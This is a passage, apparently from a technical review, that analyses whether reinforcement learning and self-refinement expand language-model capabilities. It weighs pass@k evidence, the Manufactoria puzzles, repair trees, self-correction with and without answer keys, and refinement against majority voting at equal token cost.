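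The difference between the two kinds of training is better supported. On bridge questions, the reinforcement-trained agent solved nine problems that the supervised one missed, and missed only one that the supervised one solved (p = 0.02). The supervised agent had also become repetitive, trying an average of 14.7 different sequences of queries per question over 64 runs, against 40.1 for the base agent and 45.5 for the reinforcement-trained one. But the two agents were trained on the same questions in different amounts, since the supervised one learned from 200 written solutions and the reinforcement-trained one from 16,000 of its own attempts. Supervised training also doesn't always narrow a model. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 raised the whole pass@k curve.

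With one attempt, the trained agent answered 33.5% of bridge questions correctly, slightly below the base agent's 36.3%, but it moved ahead at about four attempts. This result is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics, and it is odd for a method that rewards average success. It comes from one training run, tested at one temperature.

### What 64 failures can establish

Zhai and colleagues define an expansion of capability as solving a problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. No finite experiment can show this. It can only put an upper limit on the base model's success rate, p. After n failures, the 95% limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

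p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. For 64 failures it is 4.6%. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the limit for 256 failures as 1.2%, and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) gives it for 8,192 failures as 0.037%.

The base agent's score on bridge questions was still rising, from 67.5% at 16 runs to 77% at 64, so more runs would probably have solved some of the remaining 23 problems. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) reports a direct test of this on other problems, using only those that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. When sampled again, the same model solved about 19.5% of them within 128 new attempts.

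At that rate, a second set of runs by the untrained base agent would solve four or five of the 23 bridge questions it had missed, about as many as the trained agent gained. The second set would also miss about as many questions that the first had solved, so the evidence that training helped is that the trained agent lost few. A fair control is a fresh set of runs from the base model. Zhai and colleagues instead estimated the uncertainty by simulating new runs from each problem's observed success rate. This treats 0 out of 64 as a true rate of zero, so in the simulation the base agent can never solve a problem it missed.

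If a base model fails a problem in all 64 attempts, a trained model's result differs significantly only if it succeeds at least six times (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level). More sampling on the disputed problems would resolve much of this uncertainty with relatively few runs. Running the base agent 3,000 times on each of the five newly solved bridge questions would take 15,000 runs, compared with the 32,000 that Zhai and colleagues used for each model in each search category. If every run on a question failed, the upper limit on the base agent's success rate for that question would fall to 0.1%.

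Zhai and colleagues describe the change as reweighting strategies the base model already had, which also fits a rise from a low success rate better than a new ability. On all five questions, the base agent found the first paragraph but then wrote a poor second query or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent copied the right name from the paragraph into its next search.

### The Manufactoria puzzles

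The evidence from puzzles is much stronger. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a string of colours, and the player builds a factory that must accept some strings and reject others. The factory's parts can read and remove the first colour in the string or add a colour at the end. The researchers invented a text language for writing factories and created new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept strings that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

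Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles from the same family, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

For a single puzzle, 128 failures only limit the base model's success rate to at most 2.3%. The 12,800 failures across the family limit its average success rate to at most 0.023%, even if some puzzles are easier than others. At that limit, 1,000 attempts per puzzle would still solve only about 21% of them. The base model may have had a tiny chance of solving some of the puzzles, but sampling it a few hundred more times could not have matched the trained model's results.

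Training with a pass/fail reward alone did not work, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Suppose four attempts pass 2, 4, 4 and 6 of ten tests. A pass/fail reward gives all four zero. With partial credit, the rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the update favours the program that passed six tests.

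Partial credit alone was not enough either. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. A program can pass many tests with the wrong rule, for example by rejecting nearly everything. Sun and colleagues then switched to the pass/fail reward. The success rate barely seemed to change for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%, a jump they call "grokking".

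The switch could work because, after the first stage, complete solutions were rare but no longer practically absent. Each training step used 768 attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, about half of the steps contain at least one success for the update to reinforce. Training speeds up as the success rate rises.

Training the model on easier or related problems first, known as a curriculum, could replace partial credit. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The family about matching repeated patterns led to near-complete success on HAS, but the one about reading colours as binary numbers did not. Both families taught the invented language, so learning it can't be the whole explanation. On a harder family, PREPEND, partial credit rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote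 a program that passed every test.

The model can apply what it learns this way to new combinations. In a second set of tasks, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using problems with single features such as gravity or a moving box. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features, compared with almost none before training. It still solved almost none of the problems with special periodic motion, which needed a different approach.

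### Getting a first success

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies this situation with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and a path-finding task. The model sees a list of connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and has to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint.

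Plain reinforcement learning failed, and so did three methods designed for rare rewards. Two of the three score each reasoning step by whether it makes success more likely. They estimate this by completing the solution several times from that point, so if every completion fails, every step gets the same score. With partial credit in Manufactoria, a better program can score higher on the tests than a worse one even if neither is correct. Using stronger models to complete the solutions produced a signal, but the trained model's answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

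Mixing easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, into the training data worked. A model trained only on these easier graphs already solved about 65% of the harder ones. Other easy graphs didn't help. With only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop, and with paths of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching.

Cai and colleagues applied a curriculum to ordinary mathematics. In each of three rounds, they sampled the model up to 256 times per training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 worked solutions to such problems, written by a stronger teacher model, before training it with GRPO. Even a small increase in p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, can matter. When p is small, a group of G attempts contains a success with probability about Gp, so raising p from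 0.01% to 1% makes groups that GRPO can learn from nearly 100 times as common.

Averaged over five models and three tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Two of the tests were AIME exams with 30 questions each. On the third, MATH-500, the average gain was 5.5 points, mostly from two models. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests.

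Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model trained for long reasoning, scored 15.2% on MATH-500 at pass@1, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.8%. A limit on answer length or a formatting problem could explain this, in which case part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Cai and colleagues don't report a version with the teacher's solutions but no reinforcement learning, so the result shows that the combination can raise pass@256 but not how much reinforcement learning contributed.

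### Gains that depend on the number of turns

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of agents, using PASS@(k,T) on four tasks: crossing a grid with holes, writing programs with test feedback, calling software tools and querying databases. With the full number of turns, the trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of runs increased, up to 128. With fewer turns, the advantage shrank or disappeared. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within eight runs, before and after GRPO.

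| Task | Base, 25% of turns | Trained, 25% of turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Tool calls | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Databases | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

The larger Qwen3-8B lost even more on programming with only a quarter of the turns, falling from 42.8% to 31.5%. The tasks were still solvable, because each turn in the programming task is a complete submission and a good enough program could pass on the first. With half of the turns, the GRPO agents were ahead on every task. Trained agents don't always need that many turns, since those trained with another algorithm, PPO, beat the base models on the grid even with a quarter of them.

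Training seems to have improved recovery from mistakes more than individual decisions. When Zhu and colleagues compared single actions from the same point in the programming task, the trained agent chose the better one only 46.8% of the time. When they started both agents from a program with a deliberately introduced error, the trained agent succeeded in 38.5% of cases and the base agent in 22.9%. Recovering from an error requires more turns, which would explain why the trained agent's advantage disappears without them.

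The dependence on turns also reflects how the agents were trained. Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit at random during training and told the agent how many turns remained. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B solved 38.1% of the programming problems with a quarter of the turns, more than the base model, and 61.2% with all of them.

*KARL* (2026) makes a similar claim for a larger search agent, whose best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16. This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it sounds, because training could produce the same result by raising the success rate on every problem from 5% to 40%. The base model's pass@16 would then be 56%, and the trained agent's pass@2 would be 64%. The base model could also fail all 16 attempts at a problem despite having a 17% success rate on it.

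### Why static mathematics looks different

Task length may explain part of the difference. Suppose a task needs 20 correct decisions in a row. If the agent gets each right 70% of the time, it completes the task in 0.08% of runs, and the chance of at least one success in 128 runs is only about 10%. If training raises the rate to 90% per decision, 12% of single runs succeed. A moderate improvement on each decision then looks like a new ability, even though the base model could already get each one right most of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their agents, based on whole sequences of actions rather than single ones.

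The effect of training also depends on the base model's starting coverage. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, the base models already solved most of the mathematics problems within a few hundred attempts, sometimes by guessing the final number, so training could add few problems but could lose many rare solutions. On the HAS puzzles, the base model had no measurable coverage to lose, and a lucky guess could hardly produce a factory that passes every test.

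The training signal is the clearest difference. In ordinary RLVR, the model must find its first correct solution unaided. Sun and colleagues used partial credit or related puzzles to produce the first successes, Prakash and Buvanesh used easier graphs, and Cai and colleagues used a teacher. The mathematics results therefore describe what happens when a model trains on its own right and wrong answers, mostly to problems it can sometimes solve, and don't establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general. But the Manufactoria result doesn't show that ordinary RLVR can exceed that limit, since the same model learned nothing from the same puzzles when trained with only a pass/fail reward.

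## Refinement with tests, with an answer key and with neither

In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the trained agents gained much of their advantage by recovering from mistakes, for instance after seeing that a program had failed its tests. In other settings, a model revising an attempt may be told only that its answer was wrong, or may only be asked to look again. The refinement gain (the accuracy of the refined answer minus that of the first) can be large in one of these settings and negative in another, even for the same model and questions.

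### Counting every program in a repair tree

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested self-repair in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama. The model writes several independent drafts of a program, and the system runs them on the unit tests. If none passes, the model receives each failed draft with its error message, explains what went wrong and writes one or more repairs. The drafts and repairs form a "repair tree", which branches from the problem into drafts and from each draft into repairs.

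A tree with d drafts and m repairs of each contains d + dm programs and succeeds if any of them passes. Olausson and colleagues therefore compared it with pass@k for k = d + dm, which gives independent sampling the same number of programs. Suppose each draft or repair has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others. At least one of two drafts would then pass 19% of the time, and a tree of two drafts with ten repairs each would succeed 90% of the time. Someone who compared that tree with pass@2 would credit repair with a gain of 71 percentage points, although the repairs were no better than new drafts.

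On 300 problems from APPS, GPT-4 with ten drafts and one repair of each (k = 20) had a pass rate 1.05 times that of independent sampling. With two drafts and ten repairs of each (k = 22), the ratio was 0.97. These are relative differences, so a ratio of 1.05 would mean a pass rate of 63% if independent sampling reached 60%. GPT-4's best result on APPS was 8% above independent sampling. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of drafts.

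A repair is more useful than a fresh draft only if it is more likely to pass. For GPT-4 and the others, the two chances tended to rise and fall together, because an easy problem is easy both to solve afresh and to repair. Spreading repairs over many drafts helps because some failed drafts are nearly right and others can't be repaired. Suppose every draft has failed, 40% of them can be repaired with a 50% chance per try, and the rest can't be repaired at all. One repair of each of ten drafts then has an 89% chance of fixing at least one. Ten repairs of each of two drafts have only a 64% chance, despite using twice as many repairs, because there is a 36% chance that neither draft can be repaired.

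The count k leaves out the text of the explanations, which also takes computation to generate, but Olausson and colleagues found similar trends when they counted tokens instead. They also used the same tests to guide the repairs and to grade them. An error message could include an input the program had failed on and the expected output, so a repair might pass by fitting the tests without solving the problem in general.

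### Who explains the mistake

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were limited more by their ability to identify what was wrong with a program than by their ability to fix it. To test this, they had a stronger model explain the errors while the weaker one still wrote the code. Code Llama with explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 with explanations from GPT-4, beat both their own self-repair and independent sampling at every budget.

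They then recruited 16 programmers to explain 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. Two people explained each program, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote repairs from its own explanations.

| Difficulty of problem | Repairs passing, GPT-4's explanation | Repairs passing, person's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
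| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly inaccurate, compared with seven of the 80 from people. The people also proposed large changes, such as a different algorithm, slightly more often. All this fits the idea that diagnosis was the bottleneck, at least for 40 programs and a model from early 2023. But the 52.6% is a score for GPT-4 and a programmer together, not GPT-4 alone. Nobody recorded how long the explanations took, so the score also doesn't show whether asking a person was worthwhile.

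### Test output against a plain retry

A retry with feedback differs from a single attempt in at least three ways: the model gets another chance, it sees its failed program, and it gets information about the failure. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated these with a design borrowed from placebo trials. Three small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder each made one attempt at 378 Python tasks, then up to eight retries at the tasks they had failed. In the first condition, every retry was a fresh attempt at the original prompt. In the second, which served as the placebo, the model saw its failed program and a notice saying only that it was incorrect. The third added the real test output, and the fourth also instructed the model to diagnose the failure in words. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once.

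| Model size | First attempt | Fresh retries | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, retrying with test output improved on the first attempt by 12.2 points, less than the 18.3 points gained from fresh retries. The test output had no measurable advantage over the bare notice at any model size. Verma attributes the smaller gain from feedback to the models sticking to what they have already written. When they saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries. The disadvantage shrank as first attempts got better, and at 7 billion parameters the differences were within the noise.

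İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, reached a partly different result on harder cases. The study allowed four more attempts at each of 290 combinations of a task and a small model in which none of eight earlier samples had passed the public tests. To count as a success, an attempt also had to pass hidden tests that never appeared in the prompt. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases, and attempts prompted with only the failed code solved eight. Adding facts from the test run to the failed code brought the number back to 26. The test facts therefore helped here, but only enough to offset the harm of showing the code. Their advantage over generic filler text reversed in a small separate sample, which leaves the disagreement with Verma open. Test output did not make a small model significantly better than fresh sampling in either study.

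Larger models may benefit more from feedback. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave models released in 2024 and 2025 up to five attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, showing them the error message after each failure. For four of the models, Arimbur also measured pass@5 with independent samples. Repair solved five fewer problems than sampling for Llama 3.1 8B, the same number for Qwen3 32B, four more for Llama 3.3 70B and six more for Llama 4 Scout. These differences are small and may partly reflect temperature, which was 0 for repair and 0.8 for independent sampling.

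The names of these scores can be misleading. Verma calls the share of tasks solved within nine attempts "pass@1", and Arimbur calls the share solved within five "cumulative pass@1". Both count a task as solved if any attempt passes the tests, so they are closer to pass@9 and pass@5, except that an attempt made with feedback depends on the previous one.

### Stopping when the answer is right

Mathematics questions usually come without tests, so a model that refines its answer has to judge for itself whether its first answer was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that several reported successes at self-correction had relied on the answer key. They repeated the method with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, having each model answer a question, review its answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds.

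In the first version of the experiment, they stopped as soon as an answer matched the key. In the second, they used the key only to grade the model's answer after two rounds, so the model had to decide whether to keep or change its answer. The questions came from GSM8K and from CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions with five options each.

| Model and test | First answer | Stopping with the key | Without the key |
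|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Because the process stops at the first correct answer, GPT-3.5 can't replace that answer with a wrong one in a later review. A question therefore counts as solved if any of the three possible answers is correct, which is the rule for pass@3, though the attempts aren't independent. The score can't fall below the accuracy of the first answer, however bad the reviews are.

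Without the answer key, a model reviewing its own work can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In one GSM8K question, Terry eats two yogurts a day and can buy four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt cost $75. When asked to find problems with this answer, it said it had made a mistake and changed the total to $37.50.

Let a be the accuracy of the first answer, c the chance that refinement corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that it spoils a correct one. The refinement gain is then

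(1 − a)c − ad,

which is positive only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a/(1 − a) is about 3, so the model has to correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. For GPT-4 the ratio is 21, because there are so few wrong answers left to correct. This helps explain why the more accurate model lost more on GSM8K, 6.5 points compared with 1.2. Using the key to stop sets d to zero, which removes the difficult part of the task.

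On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 lost 34 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look somewhat relevant to the model, and that asking it to find problems with its answer pushes it towards a different option.

### Two blind guesses

Random guessing would produce most of the gain on CommonSenseQA with the answer key. GPT-3.5's first answers were right 75.8% of the time, which leaves 24.2% of questions with one wrong option eliminated and four remaining. A guess among the four is right a quarter of the time and adds 6.05 points. Three options then remain for the 18.15% of questions still unsolved, and a second guess adds another 6.05 points. The total is 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its answers.

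Two more guesses would bring the score to 100%. GPT-4 scored 85.5%, below the 91.0% for two blind guesses, probably because it often repeated an answer that had already failed, whereas the blind guesses were always new answers.

GSM8K answers are numbers, so guessing can't explain the rise from 75.9% to 84.3%. But GPT-3.5 also got up to two extra attempts, and the experiment had no control in which it answered again without a review. The 8.4-point gain therefore combines any benefit of reviewing with the benefit of retrying, and a user without the answer key would get neither benefit.

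### Weak first prompts

Refinement can also raise scores because the second prompt includes an instruction that the first should have contained. Huang and colleagues give an example from Self-Refine, an early method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own output. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, scored by the share that appeared. In Self-Refine's published results, the score rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. But the first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include every word, and missing words came up only in a later prompt.

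Huang and colleagues added this requirement to the first prompt. GPT-3.5 then scored 81.8% with a single call, compared with 61.1% when they ran the original prompts with refinement. Applying the Self-Refine prompts to the better first texts lowered the score to 75.1%. They conclude that a fair comparison requires writing the first prompt as carefully as the later ones.

The same problem can arise in code, where an error message may reveal a requirement that the first prompt left unclear. On 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Arimbur measured a rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0% to 16%, and attributes the zero partly to the required input and output format. Some of the eight newly solved problems may have needed only a change of format. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists format correction, resampling and extra computation as effects that inflate simple estimates of what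 feedback adds.

### Refinement on open-ended problems

Reasoning models, unlike GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4, write a long chain of thought before answering. They often check and revise their work within a single attempt, so their pass@1 already includes any benefit from this. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether further rounds of revision still help. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, which GPT-4.1 uses to grade the answer. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item.

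Each model had up to five turns. In the unguided setting, it was asked to improve its answer without feedback and could stop when it chose. In the guided setting, it received the checklist items that its last answer had failed. The table shows the percentage of problems each model passed, for seven of the 34 models.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unguided | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
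| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 8.5 | 8.6 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Without guidance, changes in score over five turns ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. The collapses that Huang and colleagues saw did not recur, but the gains were small. Most models stopped revising after three or four turns, although at least two-thirds of their answers still failed.

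The guided scores are much higher because the feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score. Lee and colleagues had models write most of the checklists from reference answers, so a failed item could reveal part of the solution. The guided score therefore measures how well a model follows specific instructions more than how well it reasons. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct finished nine points ahead of GPT-5 in this setting, even though GPT-5 had passed three times as many problems with its first answer.

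In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the whole checklist after its first answer, without being told which items it had failed. Its score rose from 29.5% to 70.7% on the next turn and 75.8% by the fifth, compared with 31.3% when it never saw the checklist. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that models can fix problems but can't identify them. It could equally be another case of a weak first prompt, since the model didn't know the grading criteria when it first answered. Putting the checklist in the first prompt would show how much of the gain depends on refinement.

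When Lee and colleagues gave feedback on only half of the items, the models fixed most of those and made little progress on the rest. This setting is probably the closest to ordinary use, because a person who asks for changes rarely lists everything that is wrong.

DeepSeek-R1's results show how a flat score can hide many changes. Between its second and third turns, the share of answers that satisfied every checklist item barely moved (8.5% to 8.6%), but the model went from right to wrong in 19.1% of cases and from wrong to right in only 8.1%. These cases seem to be individual checklist items, since too few full answers passed for 19.1% to become wrong. Most of the lost items must therefore have been in answers that were already failing. The model also wrote 70% less reasoning after the first turn, and mostly checked its existing answer instead of looking for a new approach.

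The results varied by subject. Without guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but both gained little in mathematics and statistics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 improved by only 0.8 points on the whole benchmark, but its answers to the 2024 AIME got better over successive turns. The 2023 claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning is therefore too general for these models. They date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may do better.

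### Retries that know they have failed

A model can also be given something between full guidance and none, by being told that its answer was wrong but not why. In *ReAPO*, Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026) use such retries mainly to train models, but they also tested them on Qwen3-1.7B-Base before any of that training. They compared two methods, each allowed k responses to each 2025 AIME problem. One drew k independent answers. The other drew k/2 answers and followed each wrong one with a retry that showed the model its failed answer and told it to try something else.

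Independent sampling was slightly better at very small budgets. At large budgets, retrying matched the success rate of 2,048 independent responses with roughly 1,200, about 1.7 times fewer. Half of those responses were first attempts, so when success is rare, this implies that a retry succeeded about 2.4 times as often as a fresh attempt on the problems that decided the score (the average of 1 and 2.4 is 1.7).

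The arrangement is a repair tree with many drafts and one repair of each, which worked best for GPT-4 on APPS. Olausson and colleagues also found that the advantage of repair grew with the budget. Verma's small models, which did worse after seeing their failures, made up to eight successive retries from a single first attempt. That may explain part of the difference in results, though the tasks and prompts also differed.

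The factor of 1.7 comes from one small model on a test with 30 questions, and it counts responses, not tokens. On each retry the model also processes the failed answer, so the saving in computation could be smaller. Lucky guesses are also a concern at these budgets, because a model told that its last answer was wrong is less likely to repeat it, so its retries may cover more numbers without any better reasoning.

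Dao and colleagues warn that this effect is stronger on multiple-choice questions, such as those in CommonSenseQA, because each failure eliminates an option. On the AIME, eliminating one of 1,000 possible answers makes almost no difference.

The retries also relied on the answer key to identify wrong answers, so someone with a new problem would need a proof checker or good tests to get the same saving.

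## Refinement against repeated sampling at equal cost

Dao and colleagues compared retries with independent answers, using the same number of responses for each. Papers that propose a refinement method often compare it instead with a single answer, or with a vote over fewer answers than the method writes. A method that calls the model seven times will usually beat a single call, but so will a majority vote over seven answers.

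Huang and colleagues found that this choice of comparison reversed the result for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. They tested GPT-3.5 on the whole GSM8K test set, with three copies and two rounds of debate. The method's inventors had compared debate with a vote over three answers, one per copy. But after two rounds each copy has written three answers, so the fair comparison is a vote over nine.

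| Responses | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, made the same argument about seven prompting strategies. They counted both queries and tokens, and found that majority voting often performed better at comparable budgets. Many of the strategies require the model to evaluate its own answers, and they concluded that the models of the time mostly couldn't do this. The evidence was thin, though, with 100 questions per dataset and no confidence intervals.

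Two studies published a week apart in the summer of 2026 revisited the question and reached opposite conclusions. One found that using tokens to generate extra answers helps more than using them for refinement, while the other found that refinement beats majority voting.

### Building the sampling baseline

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (1.5B, 3B and 7B), using 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. Two of the methods write a single answer: an ordinary chain of thought, and Plan-and-Solve, which asks for a plan first. The other five use more calls:

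- Self-Refine has the model criticize and rewrite its answer three times.
- Reflexion asks the model whether its answer is correct. If the model says no, it reflects on what went wrong and tries again, up to three times.
- A forced version of Reflexion skips the question and always makes the three retries.
- Best-of-N draws eight answers and asks the same model to pick the best.
- Debate uses three copies and two rounds.

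No method had access to the answer key. Mirzaei compared each one with a baseline that samples independent answers and votes among them, plotting the baseline's accuracy against the number of tokens generated as more answers are drawn. Token counts include everything the model generates for a question, including critiques and reflections.

Mirzaei drew 16 answers per question once and reused them for every point on this curve, because a separate experiment for each point would take a lot of compute. To estimate the accuracy of a four-answer vote, a program picks four of the 16 at random, takes the vote, and records whether it is right and how many tokens the four answers contain. It does this 200 times and averages the results. Like the unbiased estimator of pass@k, this method treats any four of the 16 as independent answers. The same procedure works on this pool for votes of every size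 from one to 16.

A method's token use will usually fall between two of these points. On MATH-500, one answer from the 7B model took 536 tokens on average and Self-Refine took 2,627, as many as 4.9 answers. Mirzaei measured votes of four and six answers, which used about 2,140 and 3,220 tokens. Self-Refine's token use is 45% of the way between them, and a straight line between the two votes' accuracies gives 73.0% at that point. A user could get this result by drawing six answers to a random 45% of the questions and four to the rest.

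Mirzaei paired the comparison by computing the difference between the method and the baseline on each question before averaging. A question that is hard for Self-Refine is usually hard for voting too, so pairing removes much of the noise. If two methods each scored about 70% on separate sets of 150 questions, the difference would have a standard error of 5.3 points. The paired differences had a median standard error of 2.6 points. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of 10,000 average differences, each computed on 150 questions drawn from the original 150 with repeats allowed.

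Testing seven methods at once also makes false positives more likely. If none of them differed from the baseline and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant at the 5% level about 30% of the time. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next smallest by six, and so on, until a result is not below 0.05. For example, if the smallest p-value is 0.005, it becomes 0.035 and passes. If the next is 0.01, it becomes 0.06 and fails, as do all the larger ones.

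### None better and ten worse

Mirzaei ran only four of the methods at 7B, so there were 36 comparisons. After the correction within each combination of model and test, the method was reliably better than the baseline in none of the comparisons and reliably worse in ten. In all ten, the model inspected its own output, through Self-Refine, forced Reflexion or Best-of-N. Only two of the ten remain reliably worse after correcting across all 36 comparisons. The table shows the results for the 7B model on MATH-500.

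| Method | Tokens generated | Accuracy | Sampling at equal cost | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 543 | 66.7% | 67.9% | −1.2 (−5.3 to +2.7) |
| Self-Refine | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
| Forced Reflexion | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) |
| Best-of-N | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% | −2.4 (−6.2 to +1.2) |

Self-Refine and chain of thought have the same accuracy. Both start from the same prompt at temperature 0, so their first answers should match, which means refinement added no accuracy. The two scores also matched in four of the other five settings, and in the fifth Self-Refine answered four fewer questions correctly. Revision did little harm here, but Self-Refine fell behind because voting would have gained about five points with the same number of tokens.

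Six of the 36 differences were positive, all from methods that cost about as much as one answer. The baseline in these cases is essentially a single answer sampled at temperature 0.7, while the methods ran at temperature 0, so much of the difference may come from temperature.

Two of the six came from Reflexion on the 1.5B model. That model labeled its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never reflected or retried, and "Reflexion" was a single chain of thought plus a short check. Someone who saw only its accuracy and compute use could have concluded that reflection was efficient. The 3B model retried on 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the MATH-500 questions, and it scored slightly below the baseline.

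### Judging and counting the same eight answers

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test because the model and a vote can choose from the same eight answers. The two methods then differ only in how they choose and slightly in how much compute they use.

| Model and test | Model's own choice | Most frequent answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 11.3 |
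| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 1.3 |

On MATH-500, the 3B model's choice was right slightly less often than a single sampled answer (55.7%), so picking at random would have worked as well. The 1.5B model chose the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time.

At 7B the differences are too small to distinguish from zero with 150 questions. The gap seems to have closed because the larger model agreed with the vote more often. On MATH-500 its choice differed from the vote on 24 questions, compared with 55 for the 1.5B model. To beat the vote, a judge must be right in more than half of the disagreements where exactly one of the two is right. The 7B model was right in about a third of these, a rough estimate because there were so few. Mirzaei had no hardware for larger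 models, so whether they judge better than a vote remains open. The results also don't apply to verifiers in general. Weaver, which combines 33 verifiers, beat majority voting by about 15 points on average.

### How far Mirzaei's result reaches

The models are small and date from 2024. Mirzaei tried one prompt per method and ran each randomized method once, so the intervals don't reflect variation between runs. With 150 questions, the study could detect only differences of about five points or more.

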